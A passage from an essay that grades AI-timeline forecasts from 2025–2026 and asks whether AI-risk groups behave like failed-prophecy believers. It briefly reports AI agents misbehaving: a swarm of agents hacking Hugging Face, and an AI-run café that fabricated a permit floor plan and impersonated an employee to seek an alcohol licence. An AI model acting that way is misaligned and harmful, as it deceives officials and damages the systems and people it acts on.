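Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each prediction he could put a number on, he calculated how fast the real world had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 100% means progress was on schedule, and 50% means it was half as fast. He combined the scores by category and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. He judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule.

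Averaging the individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%. He rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the companies had mostly increased on schedule. The choice is to his credit, since he thought other measures were better indicators of how capable AI was becoming.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain |
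| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were within about two months of one another |
| AI makes AI research noticeably faster | Far behind, partly because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began |

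The time-horizon forecast could count as a success or a failure, depending on which graph is used. The time horizons measured by METR had grown at 66% of the pace shown in the misdrawn graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version. The corrected curve is the fairer test of the model, though the public had seen the misdrawn one.

The grades can also be used to make a new forecast. The scenario's final acceleration begins at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, so the acceleration would begin in late 2027 and end in superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely, because he expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

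A critic at Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure made the scenario look more accurate than it was. The group itself estimated that the speed-up in AI research was only 17% of what it had predicted, and the critic thought most of the other measures, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, were weak evidence of what AI could do in the real world. The objection is serious because the scenario's later chapters depend on AI speeding up AI research. One of the scenario's authors replied that the companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but the reply doesn't address the shortfall in the research speed-up.

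In August the group raised its overall figure to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of questions. The group had dropped its old predictions about benchmarks, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, but it had also dropped some predictions about computing power that had gone well.

The biggest numerical miss in August was the forecast of how much attention the public would pay to AI. The chosen survey had shown no progress at all, and the group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI did seem to be more on people's minds. Critics should watch for this kind of excuse, though the group made it openly and left the bad score in. The clearest failure in the story was the chapter "China Wakes Up", because China had not merged its AI projects, as far as the group could tell.

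### The forecasters who expected a later date

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had worked with the group on the original timelines in April 2025. It put its median for a Superhuman Coder at 2032, later than any of the scenario's forecasters did, because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government interference. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their collaborator Nikola Jurkovic all moved towards FutureSearch's date. At the end of that year, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that FutureSearch had been right.

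FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published shortly after Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved back, changed FutureSearch's date to 2031 and listed parallels between the scenario and the news. In the scenario, an AI trained to write code becomes good at hacking as a side effect. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself in the scenario.

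Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, officials sideline "AI safety sympathizers" inside the company, whereas the Pentagon declared all of Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its terms, and a judge blocked the decision. A long and detailed story will resemble some later events by luck, and FutureSearch's writer admits that he can't count how many details were right. The hacking prediction deserves more credit because the scenario included the cause as well as the event. Moving a median by one year is a restrained and probably reasonable response to what the writer calls an "unnerving" number of parallels.

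### The "delayed" doom

Newspapers covered the new model in January 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. The Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post ran similar stories.

Lifland and colleagues objected that they had never been confident of 2027. Several papers confused mode and median. Measuring from the old mode rather than the old median made a shift of about two and a half years in Kokotajlo's median look like a delay of nearly four. The papers also took dates from the group's website, which by default showed results based on Lifland's estimates, and presented them as Kokotajlo's. The site identified them as Lifland's, but the group has since changed the default.

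Still, a move of two and a half years in nine months is large, and the papers were right that the date had moved later. Their more basic mistake was to treat the revision as a prophet explaining away a failure. Kokotajlo revised his forecast when 2027 was still a year away, because AI had fallen behind the schedule he had published, whereas Dorothy Martin revised her prophecy only after the saucer had failed to come.

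The title invited the misreading, because readers naturally take a date in a title as the date the authors expect. By the day of publication, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Alexander explained that the team had kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and partly because it "would be annoying to change". He suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. But in the scenario's opening, the authors called it "our best guess" about what the next decade might look like. They mentioned their uncertainty several times, but added the note on modes and medians to the foreword only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

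AI 2027 may also move too fast because it was written one period at a time, from start to finish. A story written this way can be plausible at every point and still reach its ending much sooner than its writers should expect. Suppose that a forecast has five steps, and that each has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking twelve. An author who always picks the most likely duration for each step will finish in 15 months. But the five steps take 28.5 months on average, and the chance that all of them take only three months is about 3%.

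### The November 2026 update

METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

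If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it multiplies the pace by about 1.7 by itself:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Lifland and colleagues used a figure of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. They then projected the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
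| Assume that the recent pace continues without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The methods overlap, though, because they depend heavily on data about one company.

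The group said plainly that a speed-up of 1.7 had surprised it, since the chance was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's August model. It tried to find out what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Three months earlier, it had announced that better modelling had made it somewhat more confident.

A surprise of this size is a reason to doubt both the model and the new estimate. Suppose METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if the AI speed-up really was as large as 1.7, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Somebody who fully trusted the August model would put the chance of that speed-up at 4% before the report and 20% after it. Somebody who gave equal weight to a looser model that put the chance at 30% would go from 17% to about 55%. So the forecasters' change of mind makes sense if they already had serious doubts about their model, or had other evidence. They say that they weighed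 many factors and that METR's report was the most important.

### How much the public evidence supports

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other companies go faster. Even people who had seen the removed evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

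The main public evidence is a composite score for Anthropic's models across many tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which would make the later rise look bigger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If 1.4 were the true figure and AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, not 1.7.

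Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had first endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind about what they implied. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company would naturally give more experimental computing power to researchers who had become more productive. Using another researcher's model, Tadepalli calculates that doubling this computing power relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

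On Tadepalli's figures, that explains only part of a doubling, since dividing 2 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.6 for AI and everything else. But if the true acceleration is 1.4, the remaining factor is only 1.13. The uncertainty about METR's headline number therefore makes his objection much stronger.

He also doubts that AI makes researchers several times faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best model made them 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The typical answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, which Tadepalli translates into a speed-up of about 1.3. That is probably too low, because the question compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, but it is still far below 12.

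Tadepalli also objects to the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AGI. METR studied AI that helps with AI research, and he points out that people with long timelines already expected progress to slow when AI needs data from other fields. The report gives them no reason to abandon that expectation, so it supports the group's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher better than the group's 35–65% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

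*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is closer to the forecasters' view. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned about AI, thinks their dates moved in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the change was overdue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the companies had already been saying that AI was speeding up their work, so anyone shocked by the report had failed to learn from earlier evidence.

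### The five tests

The group *fixes its terms* better than most forecasters, but its forecasts have two problems. First, its definitions of an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher depend on whether a company would choose its staff or its AI. No company is likely to face such a simple choice, and outsiders could argue for years about what it would have chosen. Second, until August 2026 the forecasters hadn't agreed whether their dates allowed for government action to slow AI down. They now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That condition is fair because they stated it beforehand. But the group is also campaigning for a slowdown, and if it succeeds, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

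AI 2027 does best at *publishing misses*. Few forecasters grade their own work prediction by prediction or report that their model gave less than a 4% chance to something they now believe has happened.

Its forecasts have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, stayed there through January 2025, rose to 2030 later that year, and fell again in 2026. A median date moves later when a year passes without notable progress, so keeping it at 2027 for two years meant treating those years as ones of notable progress. He had some reason to do so, since GPT-4 came out during that time.

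It is less clear whether the changes were in proportion to the evidence. Kokotajlo's 2025 change was larger than the passage of time alone would justify, which suggests that he was learning from slow progress and not just postponing the date. Lifland's November change was very large. In August he thought an Automated Coder was about as likely to arrive before January 2030 as after it, and he now expects a more demanding milestone by the end of 2027. He may have been too slow before or too quick now, but a single report is a narrow basis for such a large change, especially when the public can't see most of its best evidence.

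The last test is whether *related beliefs and plans change too*. *AI 2027* was explicitly "not a recommendation". In January 2026, after their timelines had lengthened for most of a year, Lifland and colleagues gave the same advice as in April 2025, that people should prepare for AGI because it might come soon. By August the group had published a plan called *AI 2040* and proposals for regulating American AI companies. In November the group called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and said that a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would make this "incredibly urgent".

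So the advice became more urgent when the forecast dates moved closer, but not noticeably less urgent when they moved further away. This may be consistent, since a median of 2030 still leaves a substantial chance of an earlier date, and preparing takes years. But the same argument would justify the same advice if the median were 2032 or 2035. The group could show that its advice depends on its forecasts by saying which proposals it would withdraw if its median moved to 2040.

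## How the wider AI risk community and its critics met surprises in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project keeps better records than almost anyone, so it may not be typical of the AI risk community. The months after August 2025 offer a rough test of how other people behave. That month OpenAI released GPT-5, which its head, Sam Altman, had compared to an expert with a PhD in every subject. It disappointed many users, and many observers decided AI progress had slowed. By December, new AI agents had reversed the mood. Within a few months, people with short timelines had therefore faced apparent evidence against their forecasts and then strong evidence for them, while sceptics had faced the reverse.

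Some critics declared victory early. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, announced that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete. But a disappointing product in 2025 couldn't refute a forecast for 2027 or 2030, and it wasn't much of a surprise to anyone following the measurements. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) says that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend and flopped only in the public's perception.

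### Later dates and unchanged worry

For a December 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or promote AI safety. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year, but they reacted in different ways.

Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, was relieved and said, "Thank God we have more time". Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI had moved to 2030, told Lovely that AI policy seemed to be getting worse, and he called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Helen Toner said the delay was small compared with an earlier shift in the opposite direction. Before ChatGPT, most people in AI had expected AGI to take many decades, and now they mostly expected it to take anywhere from a few years to 20. Geoffrey Hinton talked more about allies than dates, saying that people who are "hard to dismiss", such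 as former Google head Eric Schmidt, now call AI dangerous.

All this left them as committed to their cause as before. Whether that was reasonable depends on what each person had been worried about. A delay of a year or two gives Toner and Stuart Russell almost no reason to change their minds, because neither bases their case on AGI being close. But the physicist Max Tegmark told the Atlantic in August 2025, in *The AI doomers are getting doomier*, that "We're two years away from something we could lose control over". If he postponed that date by two years, the time left to prepare would double, and he should ask for different things or at least ask less urgently.

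Ladish's relief slightly weakens the comparison with Dorothy Martin's group. Her followers wanted the saucer to come, whereas people who fear AI generally say they would like to be wrong. But they could say this without meaning it, and some have careers that depend on the danger. The interviews also have survivorship bias, because Lovely chose prominent people who still worked on AI safety and so would have missed anyone who stopped worrying after GPT-5 and found another job.

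### When the evidence turned

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying the newest ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Tens of thousands of others had a similar experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish substantial software projects by itself. Karpathy quickly and publicly changed his mind about how useful agents were, though that doesn't necessarily mean he changed his forecast for AGI.

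Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, had spent the same weeks preparing an episode on why timelines were getting *longer*. He later called it perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". By July 2026 he had shortened his own timeline by about a year. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027, but by July he could imagine it.

He said how much each piece of evidence had shifted his view. Agents had become useful about a year earlier than he expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone had predicted. He also withdrew his January argument that much of the progress in 2025 came from letting AI use more computing power on each question, which would soon make it more expensive than human labour. New analysis suggested that on software tasks the cost had stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge. The one thing he counted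 against AGI coming soon was that AI was still bad at messy jobs such as running a shop.

Wiblin's response comes close to meeting the five tests for a changed forecast. He published his missed prediction, revised his views in both directions and also changed a related view. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he now thinks the benefits of slowing down are close to outweighing the drawbacks. He didn't give probabilities, though, and "shocked" and "imaginable" could each cover a wide range, so nobody can calculate whether he changed his forecast enough.

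### How 421 forecasters did on 2025

A survey by AI Digest allows a more exact check of people's accuracy, though not of how they responded to their mistakes. AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter, to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so the respondents were a fair sample of the people critics have in mind. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, but most of those had done so for five years or less.

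| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
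| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for mathematics and software look more impressive than they were, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the starting scores to 24% in mathematics and 71.7% in software by the time some people answered. The revenue forecasts look less impressive than they were, because the question's starting figure was out of date. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, but even someone who knew that and expected it to triple would have predicted only $19 billion.

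The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three areas. The average Brier score for those forecasts is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the worst error was to underestimate a danger.

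The group expected too much progress on one software test and too little on hacking, computer use and revenue, so it did not consistently exaggerate. It most clearly overestimated public concern, which is the error one would expect from people who hope the public will soon agree with them.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later, so a year of test scores gave outsiders little help in choosing between short and long timelines. Epoch's reviewer thought the forecasters shouldn't change their views much because of the overestimate on software, but took the higher-than-expected revenue as a sign that AI might be "an even bigger deal than we thought". Treating the two misses differently is defensible, though it could look like favouring the good news, because the software forecast was off by seven percentage points and the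 revenue forecast by nearly half the true figure. The review was a joint project with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so it wasn't fully independent.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in recommendations to the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Such AI could work alone for days or weeks, and a company could run millions of copies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the forecast that November in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI.

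The forecast was vague about probability. Anthropic's blog post used the word "expect", while the document it actually submitted said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" then. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50% and proposed a test. The forecast would clearly have failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of the following:

- carry out AI research with almost no human help
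- do nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory in most fields
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it required AI to improve far faster than the trend. So that people could check the forecast before 2027, he also worked out what it implied for 2026. If Anthropic was right, AI would make the company's research engineers almost three times as productive by June and five times by September, and would automate their work completely by December. He himself expected it to make them about 1.75 times as productive by the end of the year.

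Within months, he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. This change implies that he considered the new evidence a little over twice as likely if automation was coming by then as if it wasn't. He said he had underestimated AI's ability to do software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had thought AI could handle such tasks at about four times the length METR's tests suggested, but the true figure seemed to be about 20 times. He also listed evidence against short timelines, such as the poor judgement AI showed when he tried to automate his own safety research.

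Greenblatt may have been surprised again in late 2026. He had estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was contributing roughly that much. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's engineers have already passed the September milestone in the schedule Greenblatt wrote for the company, and his own forecast was much too low. But METR's figure is very uncertain, and powerful AI requires far more than fast engineers. Even if AI overtook the best AI researchers in February 2027, the earliest date Lifland and colleagues projected, it would have only about five months to match Nobel winners in most other subjects.

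Dario Amodei has given a time window rather than a date. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he thought it likely if AI's scaling laws, the steady gains that come from more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". The window had moved later, but he had become more confident. That could be a fair response to the faster progress of 2026. Without probabilities, though, nobody can check whether he changed his mind by the right amount, and no particular month would prove him wrong. A commenter on Greenblatt's post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, had guessed that the 2027 date was a slightly stale "company line" that Anthropic would either update or quietly drop.

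The deadlines for a smaller prediction of Amodei's have already passed. In 2025 he said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt judged that the first part had failed. In mid-2026, after both deadlines, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company added to its own software. The prediction was therefore wrong even for the company Amodei runs, though he could fairly say he was only off on timing, because AI's share did rise steeply.

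### Whether campaigning followed the misses

The 1956 theory predicts that believers recruit more after a failure, and public campaigning about AI did grow in 2025 and 2026. The Atlantic article in which Nate Soares said that time had run out appeared two weeks after GPT-5, which seems to fit the theory, but his reason was that the industry was moving too fast. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky must have written most of their book, which came out the next month, before GPT-5 existed, and MIRI had turned to public campaigning more than a year earlier.

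The largest new wave came in 2026, after progress had sped up. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the frontier*, asking for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, saying that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since the summer (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). Altman agreed. Both Amodei and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, pointed to an incident in which hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

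Amodei's case is useful because he had said beforehand what would change his mind. In January he criticised "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and argued for limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In June he proposed that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models, citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He began campaigning for stricter rules after seeing the kind of evidence he had asked for. However, he judged for himself when that evidence had arrived, and his company has a stake in how governments regulate its rivals.

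People can be mistaken about their own motives, so the order of events is better evidence than the reasons they give. If failed predictions drove recruitment, recruitment should have risen most in autumn 2025, among people whose predicted dates had just slipped. The most prominent new appeals came later, and many were from people who had never made a failed prediction. That fits the theory badly, but a few famous appeals don't show what hundreds of less visible campaigners were doing.

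Growing public concern is another possible cause, but it seems to have been a weak one in 2025, since the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem stayed below 1%. Campaigners had a larger audience by September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post spread widely.

Deciding between these explanations would require a monthly count of what the same people did, such as articles, talks and hours of volunteering, from before GPT-5 until well into 2026. Nobody seems to have made one. Researchers could use it to compare campaigners whose published dates had slipped with campaigners who had never given a date. Suppose the first group's output rose from 10 articles a month to 16 in autumn 2025, and the second group's from 10 to 15. Something that affected everyone, such as a new book, would probably explain five of the first group's six extra articles, and the missed date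 only one. If output rose mainly in 2026, when timelines were shortening, the slipped dates would be an unlikely cause.

### The sceptics' record

Some critics think the campaigning backfired. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that activists who wanted to slow AI had only sped it up. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, made a similar case the following year in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argued that people who said AGI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He thinks this may partly explain why the Pentagon was so aggressive when Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones. He also fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

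This is a serious objection to the campaign even if the forecasts are right. If AI is likely to kill everyone, helping to speed it up would be even worse. But the companies also advertised themselves, and they had a product that people wanted. By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of more than $50 billion a year, probably not mainly because people warned against them.

Marcus's own record is mixed. In summer 2025 he wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He said language models failed at telling the time and following the rules of chess, invented facts and reasoned badly. He was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which they truly acted without human help, and saw no sign that they could outcompete scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocompleting code. Within a year, agents were often completing software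 tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry.

His formal prediction, that AI would not solve *all* the listed problems within 24 to 36 months, has not failed. The period ends in 2027 or 2028, and he will be right if even one problem is still unsolved then. When he reprinted the list in 2026, he used it to support his view that short timelines had always been badly wrong. The strongest evidence for him comes from AI's attempts to run things in the real world. Wiblin describes an AI-managed café in Stockholm whose bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI also made up a floor plan for a police permit and impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence.

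Ed Zitron, a popular writer who has long argued that the AI industry is a bubble, has done much worse. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked Zitron's claims against later events.

| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini AI was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired | Gemini reached 750 million |
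| Cursor, an AI coding company, had no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |
| Language models could not improve further, for fundamental reasons (2024 and 2025) | They went on improving |

Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, plainly has no patience with Zitron, and he took his list of Zitron's predictions from ChatGPT, so it isn't a systematic sample. But he made some effort to be fair. He asked for predictions regardless of whether they had come true and dropped the ones that couldn't be tested. He also defended Zitron against critics who falsely say he predicted that OpenAI would collapse. Zitron had said it would either collapse or raise a lot more money.

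When progress continued, Zitron mostly denied it. In January 2026 he said models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", although by the middle of the year he admitted limited improvement. He also wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", while standing by his prediction, and afterwards he gave fewer dates. Some defenders say he "isn't wrong, he's just early", which is the "off on timing" defence from Tetlock's list. That defence works badly here because he said models couldn't improve, and they have since improved a great deal.

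Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, reviews other people's predictions for 2025 and suggests why so many did badly. People who dislike AI tend to assume that it is also incompetent or useless, though whether AI is good and whether it is capable are separate questions. She is as critical of people who expect AI to make everyone richer without much disruption because they like technology. People who fear AI could make a similar mistake by assuming that anything so dangerous must be very capable. The AI Digest forecasters mostly avoided this mistake, at least for one year.

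Luu wondered how long someone can keep making the same failed prediction, and looked up Paul Ehrlich, who had forecast mass starvation in the 1970s. Ehrlich said in 2015 that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". Luu had expected to find him claiming credit for averting the famine or calling its absence a lucky escape.

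## What AI risk groups might do if the predicted years pass quietly

If the early 2030s arrive without a catastrophe, some people in the AI risk community will have been badly wrong. In June 2023, about 70 people attended an AI governance event in East London, where guests stuck notes on a graph to show when they expected AGI and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The organiser recalls in *No one in my org puts money in their pension* that most notes clustered around a 25% chance of catastrophe in about 20 years. The second-largest cluster was at about a 75% chance that AI would kill everyone in around seven years, or by mid-2030.

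If those guests are still alive in 2031, the 1956 theory predicts that they will recruit harder than before, but only if they meet its five conditions.

### How far the five conditions hold

A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 has no deep conviction that it will arrive by then, though she may be sure that it would be dangerous. Campaigners tend to be more certain. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, said that AGI was 0–5 years away and that doom was about 90% likely if AGI came, according to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. The staff of an organisation that raises money to reduce the risk probably vary in their conviction, but people who doubt the risk are less likely to apply for jobs there.

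Many people have made some *commitment* because of short timelines, but most of the recorded steps are fairly easy to undo. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years. An alignment researcher told the London organiser in 2022 that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension.

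In the forum discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person whose timelines had shortened by about 20 years within months compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. They began counselling, changed career to work on AI and donated only to efforts to reduce existential risk, but kept saving for retirement. Another person felt torn about having children. A third spent two-thirds of his time in San Francisco for work while his wife and child lived in Boston.

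Giving up a pension is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Leaving aside tax and employers' contributions, someone who stops saving $10,000 a year for ten years gives up a fund of about $126,000, if investments grow at 5% above inflation, but has an extra $100,000 to spend over that time. As a compromise, *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* suggests estimating the chance that AI will *not* have transformed the world by retirement and saving that share of the normal amount. A person who puts the chance at 40% would save 40% as much, and could save more after each quiet year. If a predicted date passed, she would have little to justify, and much less than the Stop AI protesters who have been arrested or lived in homeless shelters.

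Many of the warnings are also too vague to be proved wrong. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon gave no proof and nothing for regulators to act on. An uneventful 2030 wouldn't refute the warning, because the claim is only that AI "could" kill us by then.

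The theory also applies only if believers recognise the failure. The AI Futures Project probably would, since it has graded its own predictions before. But a campaigner who never wrote down a date or a probability could sincerely think that no prediction had failed.

Believers can easily find *support* from one another, but they also disagree. Several readers of the London organiser's post replied that they still paid into their pensions, while another regretted every payment. Such disagreement makes it harder for them all to settle on one excuse for a missed prediction.

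An organisation's staff might stress the danger after a missed date because donors pay their salaries. Dissonance isn't needed to explain that, and Festinger's experiment suggests that being paid to stress the danger wouldn't strengthen their belief in it, since students paid $20 to lie changed their opinions much less than those paid $1. An organisation can also change its main activity, as MIRI has already done twice.

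A campaigner therefore comes closest to meeting all five conditions if she has named a near date, given it high odds and made a sacrifice she can't reverse. Few people on record clearly fit that description.

### New dates and no dates

The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt described three ways religious groups adapt to a failed date. As Melton summarises them, a group can set a new date, blame some force for interfering, or claim that the prophecy has at least partly come true. AI groups could do any of these. They could also stop giving dates, or their members could leave.

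Setting a new date has the longest record of any response in both religion and AI forecasting. It is justified if the forecaster moves the date by about as much as the evidence warrants and accepts some loss of trust. For example, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Suppose an observer divides their trust equally between one of these forecasters and a sceptic who says 10%, and 2027 ends without AGI. The forecaster's share of that trust should fall from 50% to 42% if they said 35%, and to 28% if they said 65%.

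If the prediction fails, the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" will make the miss look worse. The response to *AI 2027* had already shown how readers treat a year in a title.

Others might stop giving dates. Some Millerites kept their faith in the second coming but no longer said when it would happen, and Dorothy Martin later told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour. Eliezer Yudkowsky has mostly stopped giving dates too. Soares compares his confidence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing but not of which piece would checkmate him. But Soares also thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years, and that prediction can still fail.

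Someone who has learned that she can't forecast dates can reasonably stop giving them, but she should then also stop saying that time has nearly run out. Her own plans are a useful check. If she still refuses to save money for 2045, she has an estimate that she isn't sharing. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that his behaviour seems to reveal a median estimate well before 2050.

### Saying that the warning worked

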